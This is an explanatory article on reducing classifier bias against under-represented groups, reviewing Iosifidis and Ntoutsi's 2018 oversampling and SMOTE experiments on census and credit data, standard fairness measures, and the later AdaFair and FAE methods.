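# Iosifidis and Ntoutsi on reducing bias by augmenting training data

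## Why do classifiers err more on some groups, and at what stages can this be corrected?

Classifiers, programs that assign people or things to categories, tend to make more mistakes about groups that have few records in the training data. In a short workshop paper, *Dealing with Bias via Data Augmentation in Supervised Learning Scenarios* (2018), the computer scientists Vasileios Iosifidis and Eirini Ntoutsi proposed adding records from such groups before training begins, either by copying existing records at random (oversampling) or by generating artificial records that lie between real ones (SMOTE).

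Their main test case was a set of US census records from the mid-1990s. Each record lists one person's attributes, such as age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, sex and race, and has a label, called the class, of high-income (above 50,000 dollars a year) or low-income. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule that predicts the class from the attributes with few mistakes. The rule then predicts the class of new people. Sex and race are protected attributes, which are personal characteristics on which decisions should not discriminate. Women are a protected group, since a classifier may disadvantage them because of their sex. Ordinary training counts the total number of mistakes, regardless of whom they affect.

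### Causes of unequal error

The training set that Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used has 22,648 low-income and 7,468 high-income records. This is class imbalance, meaning that one outcome is much rarer than the other. A rule that labels everyone low-income is right on 75% of these records without having learned anything. An algorithm that minimises total mistakes therefore tends to label doubtful cases low-income, so most of its errors are on high-income people.

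Among high-income people, the error rate is higher for women than for men. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) found that the share of people in the census data with high incomes is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women, or roughly 30% against 11%. A classifier is therefore even more likely to label a doubtful case as low-income if the person is a woman.

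The same training set is also imbalanced by group, with 20,348 men and 9,768 women, and 25,915 white people and 4,201 people of all other races. This imbalance harms the smaller group when the attributes relate to the outcome differently in the two groups. Suppose long working hours were a good sign of high income among men but a poor one among women. A single rule fitted to everybody would mostly follow the men's pattern, because men make up two thirds of the records. If the pattern were the same in both groups, being small would harm the smaller group much less.

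Iosifidis and Ntoutsi name under-representation as one of the main reasons classifiers discriminate. Their example is medical data with too few observations of some disease, from which a classifier learns to label ill patients as healthy. This example involves a rare class rather than a small group, but the two problems occur together in the census data, where one subgroup (a combination of group and class), high-income women, makes up less than 4% of the records.

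Deleting the protected attribute does not necessarily remove bias, because other attributes can act as proxies for it. In the census data, for example, the family roles "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, which classify by working through a sequence of simple questions, with and without the protected attribute. On the census data, the gap between the shares of men and women whom the tree predicted to be high-income was 16.48 points with sex included and 16.65 points without it. Deletion worked better on a Dutch census, where the gap fell from 34.91 to 17.92 points, so its effect depends on how well the remaining attributes substitute for the deleted one.

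Biased labels are the hardest cause to deal with. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau whose records count a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, in a period when companies favoured white men for board positions. A classifier that reproduces those labels perfectly has zero measured error, but it also reproduces the preference. Adding records does not help, because a copied record keeps its label. In the census data the label is a reported income, so this problem arises only if someone treats predicted income as a measure of merit.

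### Measuring the difference

There is no single test of fairness. Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, a survey that Iosifidis co-wrote, count more than 20 definitions in the computer science literature. Three of them, which Ntoutsi (2025), in *Bias & Fairness in AI Systems*, singles out as popular measures for comparing groups, are enough to follow the work on data augmentation. Take invented results for 200 men and 100 women, with "high-income" as the favourable prediction:

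| | High-income, predicted high | High-income, predicted low | Low-income, predicted high | Low-income, predicted low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 14 | 126 |
| Women | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 |

Statistical parity means that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate:

P(predicted high | man) = P(predicted high | woman)

Here the rates are 62/200 = 31% for men and 14/100 = 14% for women, a gap of 17 points.

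Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable prediction, in this case those who really have a high income:

P(predicted high | high-income man) = P(predicted high | high-income woman)

The classifier finds 48 of 60 such men (80%) and 10 of 20 such women (50%).

Equalized odds keeps that condition, which amounts to equal false negative rates, and adds equal false positive rates:

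P(predicted high | low-income man) = P(predicted high | low-income woman)

The false positive rates are 14/140 = 10% for men and 4/80 = 5% for women, so the classifier fails both criteria. Yet its accuracy is nearly the same for men (87%) and women (86%), because most women in the example are low-income and the classifier usually labels them correctly. Comparing accuracy by group can therefore hide that the classifier misses half of the high-income women.

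Balanced accuracy deals with the rare class. It is the average of the shares correctly classified in each of the two classes:

½ × (correct high-income / all high-income + correct low-income / all low-income)

That gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (58/80 + 202/220) = 82.2%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 260/300 = 86.7%. A classifier that labelled all 300 people low-income would satisfy all three fairness conditions, because every rate would be zero in both groups. Its ordinary accuracy would be 73%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Fairness figures are therefore hard to interpret without balanced accuracy or a similar measure.

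The measures can also conflict. In the example, 30% of the men and 20% of the women are high-income, so a perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds but not statistical parity. To reach parity, it would have to misclassify at least ten people, for instance by labeling ten low-income women high-income. Kamiran and Calders proved that, starting from a perfect classifier, each point taken off the parity gap lowers accuracy in proportion to the smaller group's share of the data. In the census data, where women are a third of the records, closing the whole gap would lower accuracy by about 6.5 points.

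### Before, during and after training

Ntoutsi and colleagues group correction methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the learning algorithm, and post-processing changes the trained model or its outputs. The pre-processing methods they list are relabeling some records, weighting records differently, and selecting records.

Kamiran and Calders had developed a method of each kind from 2009 onwards, and their 2011 article works through relabelling and weighting on one small example. Ten people apply for jobs, and four of the five men and two of the five women succeed, a gap of 40 percentage points. Both methods are meant to produce a training set with no gap and the same overall success rate.

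Massaging changes labels, using a preliminary classifier that scores each applicant's likelihood of success. The number of pairs to relabel is the gap in success rates times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total number of applicants, or 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. Massaging therefore relabels the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) as successful and the successful man with the lowest score (69%) as rejected, leaving three of five successful in each group. Choosing people near the decision boundary limits the loss of accuracy, because their labels were the least certain under the preliminary classifier.

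Reweighting keeps the labels unchanged and gives each record a weight, which is the frequency its subgroup would have if sex and success were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeed, so successful women should make up 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. The weighted success rate is then 60% for both women and men.

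For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders copy or drop records so that each group's size reflects its weight. Among the ten applicants, the number of successful women would go from two to three, rejected women from three to two, successful men from four to three, and rejected men from one to two. Uniform sampling picks the records to copy or drop at random, whereas preferential sampling picks those nearest the decision boundary. Preferential sampling and massaging gave the best results on the census data. With a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap in predictions on unaltered test data from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

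Pre-processing requires access only to the training data, so it can be used with any learning algorithm. Its weakness, according to Ntoutsi and colleagues, is that most of these methods are rules of thumb whose effect on the final classifier is poorly controlled. A balanced training set makes balanced predictions more likely, but the algorithm can still learn the old pattern through proxies.

In-processing gives more direct control and requires access to the algorithm itself. A common version adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

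total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and a larger λ allows more mistakes but narrows the gap between groups. AdaFair, which Iosifidis and Ntoutsi published in 2019, also intervenes during training, but it does so by changing the weights of records. Ntoutsi considers in-processing often more effective than pre-processing, although each in-processing method is tied to a particular kind of learner.

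Post-processing suits an organisation that has bought a finished classifier and cannot retrain it. If the classifier gives each person a score, the organisation can use a different cut-off for each group. In the invented example, it could lower the cut-off for women until the classifier identified 16 of the 20 high-income women, the same 80% as among men. More low-income women would probably pass the cut-off as well. The organisation needs only the scores, some labelled cases for setting the cut-offs, and each person's group when it makes the decision. Kamiran and Calders avoid using a person's group at that point in their methods, because whoever is legally responsible for the decisions may be unable to defend treating two people with the same score differently. Other post-processing methods change the model itself, for example by changing the labels at the ends of a decision tree's branches,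 so they need access to more than its outputs.

Methods at all three stages usually require data on who belongs to which group, at least for the training set. Ntoutsi and colleagues point out that European data protection law often requires explicit consent to use some of this data, such as ethnicity. They also found no conclusive evidence in 2020 on which stage works best, partly because methods are designed for different definitions of fairness and are hard to compare.

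### From rare classes to small groups

The 2018 proposal is a pre-processing method that takes its techniques from research on class imbalance. Chawla and colleagues published SMOTE in 2002 to add artificial examples of a rare class, and Iosifidis and Ntoutsi present both of their techniques as existing treatments for imbalance. Imbalance was also relevant to their earlier paper, *Large Scale Sentiment Learning with Limited Labels* (2017), which deals with classifying opinions when only a few texts have labels. The usual approach is semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier trained on the labelled texts labels some of the others, and its most confident predictions join the training data for the next round. If one class dominates at the start, most of the confident predictions fall into that class, and the imbalance can grow with every round.

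In the semi-supervised part of his thesis, *Semi-supervised learning and fairness-aware learning under class imbalance*, Iosifidis uses augmentation to balance the classes between rounds. He reports that this stops the imbalance from spreading and clearly outperforms the standard procedure. In the fairness part, he criticizes existing methods for judging a classifier by its overall error rate, which leaves high error on the rare class, and proposes methods at all three stages that take every class into account. The 2018 paper acknowledges funding from the opinion-mining project OSCAR (*Opinion Stream Classification with Ensembles and Active leaRners*), and the DFG's final report on that project describes its algorithms as having great potential for fairness-aware learning.

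Uniform sampling, an earlier fairness method, already copied records at random, but Iosifidis and Ntoutsi had a different aim. Kamiran and Calders remove the link between group and class and otherwise keep the proportions of the data. Their weights would raise the effective number of high-income women in the 2018 census training set from roughly 1,100 to about 2,400, but men would still outnumber women two to one. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi changed the proportions, either by adding women until they equalled men in number or by adding only women from the rarer class. They judged the result by how many people in each subgroup the classifier got right.

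## What did the 2018 paper do, and what did it find?

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi wanted a classifier to label more people in the protected group correctly without becoming worse overall. They used two techniques, copying and interpolation, and combined each with different choices of which people to add to the training data.

### Oversampling and SMOTE

Oversampling copies randomly chosen records from the part of the data that is too small until that part reaches the desired size, and it can copy the same person's record several times. The copies add no new information, so the effect is much the same as giving some records more weight.

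Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) explain in *SMOTE* why copying rare records can make a decision tree generalise poorly. A tree divides the data into regions and labels each region with its most common class. If three rare records lie in a region full of common ones, they get the common label. Once each has many copies, the tree can fit the training data better with a tiny region around each of the three, but those regions do little to classify similar records outside the training data. In their example, mammography data in which 260 of 11,183 samples were calcifications, heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE did, and those trees recognised fewer of the calcifications.

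SMOTE creates records that resemble real ones without repeating them:

1. Take a record x from the part of the data that needs more records.
2. Find its nearest neighbours within that part, usually five.
3. Pick one of these neighbours at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and place the new record that fraction of the way from x to the neighbour:

new = x + λ(neighbour − x)

Suppose x is a woman aged 40 who works 38 hours a week, and the neighbour is a woman aged 50 who works 46 hours. With λ = 0.25, the synthetic woman is 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 42.5 years old and works 38 + 0.25 × 8 = 40 hours. Other values of λ give other points on the straight line between the two women. The pseudo-code that Chawla and colleagues printed draws a new λ for every attribute instead of using one for the whole record, so the new record can land anywhere in the rectangle that has the two women at opposite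 corners. Lichtenwalter (2008) followed this pseudo-code when writing *SMOTE.java*, the SMOTE program for Weka, the machine-learning software that Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used.

Interpolation does not work for categories such as occupation, since no value lies halfway between nurse and farmer. In the version of SMOTE for mixed data, the new record instead takes the most common value among the neighbours. Lichtenwalter's program also counts the original record's value. With Weka's default of five neighbours, the program counts six values, and a tie goes to whichever value comes first in the file's list of categories. The only exception is the attribute that the user wants to balance, so if the aim is more women, every new record is a woman.

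Chawla and colleagues had already tried SMOTE on the same census data. Unusually, it did worse than deleting some of the low-income records, and leaving out the categorical attributes did not help. They suspected that high-income people differ so much from one another in their numeric attributes that the points SMOTE creates between them often fall among low-income people.

### Whom to add

In the 2018 paper's notation, SMOTE(Gender) and OverSample(Gender) add women of any income to balance the numbers of women and men. SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) and its oversampling counterpart balance the income classes among women by adding only high-income women, to match the number of low-income women.

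For comparison, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi also balanced the two classes in the ordinary way, without regard to group. They repeated the experiments for race, with everyone not recorded as white in one group.

### Data and design

The paper's description of the census data mixes up two datasets. It gives 48,884 records with 41 attributes from surveys in 1994 and 1995. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, lists two separate datasets. Adult has 48,842 records and 15 attributes from 1994, while KDD Census-Income has 299,285 records and 41 attributes from 1994–95. Low-income people outnumber high-income people by about 3 to 1 in Adult and 15 to 1 in KDD Census-Income. The ratio in the 2018 training set is 3.03 to 1, so the experiments almost certainly used Adult. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi removed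 duplicates and records with missing values, leaving 45,175 records.

The second dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s, whom it classes as good or bad credit risks.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi trained on two thirds of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over several runs with different random choices. They added records only to the training set. This matters because a classifier trained on copies of the test records, or on points interpolated between them, gets misleadingly good scores. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of SMOTE research, estimate that 37% of applied studies make this mistake.

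Iosifidis and Ntoutsi trained two kinds of classifier, Naive Bayes and J48. For the high-income and low-income classes, Naive Bayes multiplies the class's overall share by the frequency of each of a person's attribute values within that class, then picks the class with the larger product. J48 is Weka's decision tree.

AUC and F1 measure overall performance. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. F1 combines the fraction of a class's members that the classifier identifies with the fraction of its predictions of that class that are correct.

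### Results on the census data

Before augmentation, the classifiers made many errors on high-income women. Copying women at random reduced these errors, as did adding only high-income women with either technique. SMOTE(Gender) did not have a good effect. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi report the same pattern for race. They show these results only in charts of the percentage of each subgroup classified correctly, and give no figures in the text for the size of the improvement.

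For overall performance the paper does give figures:

| Training set | Naive Bayes AUC | Naive Bayes F1 | J48 AUC | J48 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.902 | 0.814 | 0.893 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE(Class) | 0.902 | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.845 |
| OverSample(Class) | 0.902 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| SMOTE(Gender) | 0.898 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.849 |
| OverSample(Gender) | 0.901 | 0.816 | 0.864 | 0.844 |
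| SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) | 0.895 | 0.817 | 0.892 | 0.849 |
| OverSample w.r.t. Class(Gender) | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.870 | 0.841 |

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi conclude that performance did not drop, which is a fair description of SMOTE but wrong for J48 with copied records. With SMOTE, no AUC on the census data fell by more than 0.007, including in the experiments on race. With J48, OverSample(Class) cut the AUC from 0.893 to 0.812, and the other four forms of copying lowered it to between 0.863 and 0.885. The likely reason is the one Chawla and colleagues gave. OverSample(Class) leaves about three copies of each high-income person, and the tree fits a region containing three copies of one person as if it were a reliable pattern. Copying seems to have caused overfitting here, although Iosifidis and Ntoutsi present augmentation as a way to prevent it.

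Naive Bayes doesn't have this weakness. Randomly copying examples within a class barely changes how often each attribute occurs in that class, and alters only the class's share of the data. This raises every person's estimated chance of a high income but keeps their ranking the same, so the AUC stays at 0.902.

A steady AUC is also weaker evidence than it seems, because AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff the classifier uses to separate high from low income. Resampling mostly shifts that cutoff, so the classifier can correctly identify more high-income women, but also mislabel more low-income people as high-income, while the AUC hardly changes. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat untreated data in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that combines the shares of each class correctly identified, but in only 49.7% on AUC.

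### Who the added women were

The paper lists how many records of each class, sex and race every training set contained, but not how many high-income women, though this can be inferred. OverSample w.r.t. Class(Gender) added 8,677 high-income women, which appears to be the number of low-income women in the original training set. Subtracting that from the set's 9,768 women leaves 1,091 high-income women. SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) confirms this count, since it added 7,585 high-income women, which brings the total to 8,676, one fewer than 8,677. The implied 89% low-income share among women also matches the share that *FairTest* (2015) reports for Adult.

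The same subtraction shows what each method did to the training data:

| Training set | High-income women | High-income share of women | High-income share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,091 | 11.2% | 31.3% |
| SMOTE(Class) | 1,273 | 12.8% | 60.5% |
| OverSample(Class) | 3,308 | 27.6% | 58.1% |
| SMOTE(Gender) | 1,323 | 6.5% | 31.3% |
| OverSample(Gender) | 2,748 | 13.5% | 31.3% |
| SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) | 8,676 | 50.0% | 31.3% |
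| OverSample w.r.t. Class(Gender) | 9,768 | 53.0% | 31.3% |

SMOTE(Gender) added 10,580 synthetic women, of whom only 232 (2.2%) were high-income, compared with 11.2% of the real women. High income therefore became rarer among women in the training data, which explains why balancing the sexes this way failed to help high-income women.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi attribute this to the small number of high-income women, whose synthetic neighbours tend to take on the properties of low-income women. When the program balances gender, it treats income like any other category and fills it in by a vote among six real women. A synthetic woman comes out high-income only if at least three of the six are. If the neighbours were drawn at random from all women, between 0.2% and 2.2% of the synthetic women would be high-income, depending on how ties are broken. The actual figure is at the top of that range.

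In the original data, women make up 14.6% of high-income records and 38.3% of low-income records, so Naive Bayes multiplies the estimated odds of a high income by 0.146 / 0.383 = 0.38 if the person is a woman. SMOTE(Gender) lowers this factor to 0.30, while SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) raises it to 1.50.

After balancing within the group, half of the women in the training data have high incomes, but fewer than a third of the men do. A classifier trained on these data will find more high-income women, but it is also likely to label more low-income women as high-income. This could replace one gap between the sexes with a gap in the other direction, a risk the paper does not discuss.

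Copying avoids the vote, since each copy keeps the income of the original record. But OverSample(Gender) added 1,657 high-income women, or 15.7% of the new records, when a random draw from all women should have added about 1,180. The difference is far too large to be chance, and the authors do not explain it. Some of the benefit they saw from copying women may come from this surplus.

The vote also affected race. All 7,585 women whom SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) added were white. The equivalent oversampling method made 8,677 copies, of which 1,101 (12.7%) were of women of other races, which suggests that about one in eight of the real high-income women was not white. When SMOTE was used to balance the classes among people who were not white, only 80 of the 2,860 synthetic high-income people were women. In both cases, SMOTE enlarged one disadvantaged group mainly with people who were advantaged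 on the other attribute.

Ordinary class balancing with SMOTE had a similar effect. Only 182 of the 15,180 high-income people it added were women, and the gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes in the training data grew from 20 to 48 percentage points.

High-income women are scarce in the Adult dataset partly because its income threshold is 50,000 dollars. According to *Retiring Adult* (2021), that income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population in 1994 but at the 89th for women. Since almost all women fall below the threshold, models trained on Adult tend to be more accurate on women overall. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi describe the opposite pattern in their introduction, with more errors for under-represented groups. In Adult, the difficulty lies with high-income women, and a lower threshold would make that subgroup larger.

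### German Credit

The German Credit training set has 666 records, covering 461 men and 205 women. Across both sexes, 466 people are good risks and 200 are bad risks. Adding bad-risk women until they equalled good-risk women improved the classifiers' recognition of bad-risk women the most. Balancing the numbers of men and women, by either technique, made that recognition worse. With SMOTE, the reason may again be the mix of women added, since only 33 of the 256 (13%) were bad risks, compared with about 37% of the original women. That explanation doesn't fit copying, where 114 of the 261 added women (44%) were bad risks.

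Augmentation raised some overall scores and lowered others. Naive Bayes had an AUC of 0.770 and an F1 of 0.718 on the original data, and its AUC ranged from 0.752 to 0.772 after augmentation. J48 had an AUC of 0.686 and an F1 of 0.699 on the original data, and its AUC ranged from 0.645 to 0.695 after augmentation.

These results deserve little weight. SMOTE(Class) and SMOTE(Gender) have identical scores on all four measures, although their training sets differ in both class and sex. A copying error in the table is the most plausible explanation. The test set also contains only about 33 bad-risk women, so a single person changes that subgroup's result by three percentage points.

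The dataset has no attribute for sex, so Iosifidis and Ntoutsi derived it from one that combines sex with marital status. A corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that sex cannot be determined this way, because single men share a code with women who are not single. Some of the people labeled as women in the experiment were therefore probably single men.

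Even with correct data, the change might not have been good for women. Recognising more bad-risk women means refusing credit to more women, which may make the classifier more accurate. But equal opportunity concerns the women who would repay a loan, and the text does not report whether the classifiers became better or worse at recognising them.

### How far the conclusions hold

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi conclude that augmentation can reduce classification error for groups that suffer discrimination. They calculate none of the standard fairness measures, although their charts show the rates needed to check equalized odds. They don't give the differences between those rates, so a reader cannot tell whether augmentation narrowed the gap between men and women, left it unchanged because both improved, or reversed it. They also don't report how much the results varied between runs.

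Iosifidis and Ntoutsi do not compare augmentation with any other remedy. They cite Kamiran and Calders's preferential sampling and relabelling but do not run either. Lowering the classifier's cut-off for women might have achieved the same result without new records. On the related problem of rare classes, Intharah and colleagues found that a cut-off tuned on the training data beat SMOTE at balancing the share of cases correctly identified in each class, at least with two stronger classifiers, random forests and gradient boosting.

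The paper's best-supported finding is narrower than its conclusion and comes from comparing two versions of SMOTE. SMOTE(Gender) added 10,580 women and SMOTE w.r.t. Class(Gender) added 7,585, but only the second helped high-income women, and it did so with both classifiers. The benefit depended on the income of the added women, so anyone using this method has to choose records by both group and class.

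## Why did the authors move from balancing data to changing the learning algorithm?

Two reasons stand out in Iosifidis and Ntoutsi's 2019 papers. Correcting the data reduced discrimination with some classifiers but failed with others, and existing fairness methods often equalised error rates by neglecting the rare class. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi cite their 2018 workshop paper there as an example of pre-processing, but they don't say that its results led them to change their approach.

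### Correcting data as it arrives

In *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (2019), Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi still corrected the data. They studied data streams, in which records keep arriving and the relation between attributes and outcome can change. A classifier that starts out fair may become unfair as it learns from new records.

Iosifidis and colleagues treated the census data as a stream and split it into chunks of 1,000 records. The classifier first predicted the incomes in each chunk. If it labelled a smaller share of women than of men as high-income, they corrected the chunk by massaging or reweighting before the classifier learned from it. They tolerated no gap, so they had to correct almost every chunk.

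The best result came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a person according to the ten most similar people in the previous chunk. With massaging, its statistical parity gap fell from 19% to 4%, while its accuracy fell by about one point. Reweighting had no effect on this classifier, which ignores weights. Naive Bayes still discriminated after massaging.

Iosifidis and colleagues had expected that some classifiers might stay unfair even when trained on corrected chunks of data. As next steps, they proposed finding the best correction for each kind of classifier and building fairness into the learning algorithm itself.

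Ntoutsi took the second step the same year with Wenbin Zhang. Their method, FAHT, is a decision tree for data streams. Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Fairness and Explainability in AI*, a course that Ntoutsi co-taught. An ordinary tree chooses each question by how well it separates the classes. FAHT also factors in how much the question would reduce the gap between groups.

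### Why equal error rates are not enough

*AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) starts from a weakness in how researchers judged fair classifiers. Most methods tried to keep overall accuracy high while closing the gap between groups. In the census data, where 24% of people are high-income, a classifier that labels everyone low-income is 76% accurate and satisfies equalized odds, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

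Iosifidis and Ntoutsi argued that several fairness methods narrowed the gap between men and women by finding fewer high-income people in both groups, which barely lowers overall accuracy when high-income people are rare. They concluded that a fairness method also has to deal with class imbalance.

### How AdaFair works

AdaFair is a form of boosting, which trains many simple classifiers, called weak learners, in sequence. Each gives more weight to the records that earlier ones got wrong, and the resulting ensemble classifies records by weighted vote. In AdaFair, each weak learner is a decision tree that splits the data once. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi expected unfairness to be easier to correct in many small models than in one complex model.

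The standard algorithm, AdaBoost, considers only errors. AdaFair adds a measure of unfairness:

1. Give every record the same weight.
2. Train a weak learner on the weighted records. Its voting power is α = ½ ln((1 − err) / err), where err is the share of the total weight that it misclassifies.
3. Add it to the ensemble, and measure how much the ensemble's false negative and false positive rates differ between men and women.
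4. In each class, find the group with the higher error rate. For members of that subgroup whom the newest weak learner misclassified, set u to the size of the gap. For everyone else, set u to zero.
5. Raise the weights of all misclassified records, rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and return to step 2.

The update for a misclassified record is:

new weight = old weight × e^(α × confidence) × (1 + u)

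Confidence is how strongly the weak learner predicted the wrong class, so a record misclassified with high confidence gains more weight than a borderline one.

Suppose the ensemble misses 50% of high-income women and 30% of high-income men. The gap is 20 points, so u is 0.2 for misclassified high-income women. The newest weak learner has an error of 31%, which gives α = 0.4. It labels one of these women low-income with a confidence of 0.8. Before rescaling, her weight is multiplied by e^0.32 × 1.2, or about 1.65. For a high-income man misclassified with the same confidence, the factor is 1.38. After five such rounds in a row with the same gap, her weight would have grown about 2.5 times as much as his. As the gap closes, u shrinks towards zero, and if the gap reverses, high-income men receive the extra weight.

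The printed formula for u has a sign error. It gives the extra weight to the subgroup with the lower error rate, although the text makes clear that the disadvantaged subgroup should receive it. The journal version, *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* by Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), repeats the error. This matters to anyone who programs the method from the equations.

After 200 rounds, AdaFair keeps only the first θ weak learners, choosing the θ that minimises the sum of the balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) and the two gaps in error rates. This step deals directly with class imbalance. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used ordinary error instead, AdaFair still equalised the groups' error rates but found fewer high-income people. On the Adult census data, balanced error raised the share of high-income people found by 18 points among women and 15 among men, but lowered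 the share of low-income people classified correctly by about 5 points in both groups.

AdaFair intervenes during training, but it is closely related to the 2018 method because both can give high-income women more influence on the classifier. The 2018 method rebalances the data once, before training, and decides how many records to add by counting. AdaFair rebalances after every round and bases the extra weight on the errors the ensemble still makes. It can therefore respond if a correction goes too far, whereas the 2018 method cannot because the number of added records is fixed. However, AdaFair works only with boosting.

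### AdaFair on four datasets

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi tested AdaFair on four datasets, training on half of each and averaging over ten random splits. Two were the census datasets, Adult and KDD Census, with women as the protected group. The third, Bank, covers 40,004 contacts in a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, 11% of whom took out a deposit, with married people as the protected group. The fourth, Compas, covers 5,278 people with criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict who will be re-arrested within two years. Its two classes are nearly equal in size. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi measured unfairness by adding the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates.

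The clearest result came from KDD Census, where only 6% of people are high-income. The equalized odds difference was 2% for AdaFair and 28% for AdaBoost. An earlier method by Krasanakis and colleagues, which also adjusts weights during training, matched AdaFair's 2% but found fewer than 20% of the high-income people in either group, while AdaFair found more than 80% in both. The 2022 version of AdaFair, which drops the confidence score and sets aside separate data for choosing θ, found more than 65%, so the size of AdaFair's lead depends on details of the design.

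On Adult, AdaFair correctly identified a larger share of high-income people than the method of Krasanakis and colleagues, by 29 percentage points for women and 22 for men, although its equalized odds difference was 3 points larger. On Bank, the share of depositors it identified was about 33 points higher in each group than with the best competing fairness method. On Compas, where neither class is rare, AdaFair had no such advantage, and the method of Krasanakis and colleagues was slightly better on both fairness and balanced accuracy. This pattern supports the argument about rare classes.

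Iosifidis and Ntoutsi also tested a variant that measured the unfairness of only the newest weak learner instead of the whole ensemble. The equalized odds difference rose by 52 points on Adult, 15 on Bank, 15 on Compas and 45 on KDD Census. A weak learner that tests only one condition can disadvantage women in one round and men in the next, so the extra weight kept switching between them. With the full method, the gaps settled to within about 5 points of zero. Extra weight therefore helps a disadvantaged subgroup only if the algorithm identifies that subgroup from the errors of the whole ensemble.

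Iosifidis and Ntoutsi also tested SMOTEBoost, which adds synthetic records of the rare class in every boosting round, to see whether correcting class imbalance was enough to make a classifier fair. On KDD Census its equalized odds difference was 36%, worse than AdaBoost's 28%. This fits the 2018 data, where ordinary class balancing with SMOTE added almost only men to the high-income class.

SMOTEBoost balances the classes without regard to group, so comparing AdaFair with it does not test balancing the classes among women, the 2018 option that helped high-income women. Neither version of the AdaFair paper compares AdaFair with that option.

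### Balancing subgroups without synthetic records

The nearest test is in *FAE* by Iosifidis, Fetahu and Ntoutsi (2020), which combines balanced data with a shifted cut-off. FAE balances the data by leaving records out. It keeps all the high-income women and draws equally large samples of low-income women, high-income men and low-income men. It repeats this many times, so that records left out of one balanced sample can appear in another, then trains an AdaBoost ensemble on each and combines the ensembles' votes. With the subgroup sizes of the 2018 training set, FAE would draw 28 balanced samples of about 4,400 records each.

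FAE then checks whether the combined classifier finds the same share of high-income men and women in the training data. If it does not, FAE lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group until the shares match.

Iosifidis and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together. The equal opportunity gap below is the share of high-income men found minus the share of high-income women found, in percentage points, on Adult:

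| Method | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 76.56% | 11.92 |
| Class balancing only (EasyEnsemble) | 80.58% | 15.72 |
| Subgroup balancing only | 80.91% | −4.31 |
| Shifted cut-off only | 76.86% | −2.99 |
| FAE (subgroup balancing and shifted cut-off) | 81.09% | 1.52 |

Balancing the classes alone helped the classifier recognise high-income people but widened the gap between the shares of high-income men and women it missed. Balancing all four subgroups kept that improvement and shrank the gap by almost two thirds, but the classifier now missed a larger share of the men. The 2018 option might overshoot further, because it made high incomes more common among women than among men in the training data, whereas FAE makes them equally common.

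Iosifidis and colleagues argue that work on the training data is important but "in itself is insufficient". Their results on Adult give this only modest support, because balancing the subgroups produced most of the reduction in the gap. Shifting the cut-off then reduced the remaining gap from 4.31 points to 1.52. These figures are averages over ten random splits, but the paper does not report the variation between splits, so it is hard to tell how reliable the second reduction is.

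The Bank results are stronger evidence for combining the two steps. Shifting the cut-off alone produced a gap of 30.58 points, far worse than AdaBoost's −6.25. Subgroup balancing alone brought the gap to 2.21 points, and both steps together brought it to −0.12. Class balancing alone, which had widened the gap on Adult, narrowed it slightly here to −4.52.

FAE combines a balanced training set with a shifted cut-off. Its results also complicate the idea that changing the algorithm was an improvement on balancing the data. In the 2022 paper, Iosifidis and colleagues compared FAE with a version of AdaFair designed for equal opportunity. The two reached similar fairness and balanced accuracy on all four datasets. AdaFair was about one percentage point more accurate on Adult. On Bank, FAE correctly identified 17 percentage points more of the depositors in both groups, but also wrongly labelled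 more people as depositors.

### Later methods

The same group carried these ideas into three later systems. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2021) presents FABBOO, which returns to data streams. FABBOO gives more weight to whichever class is currently rare and adjusts the protected group's cut-off according to the gap that has built up since the stream began.

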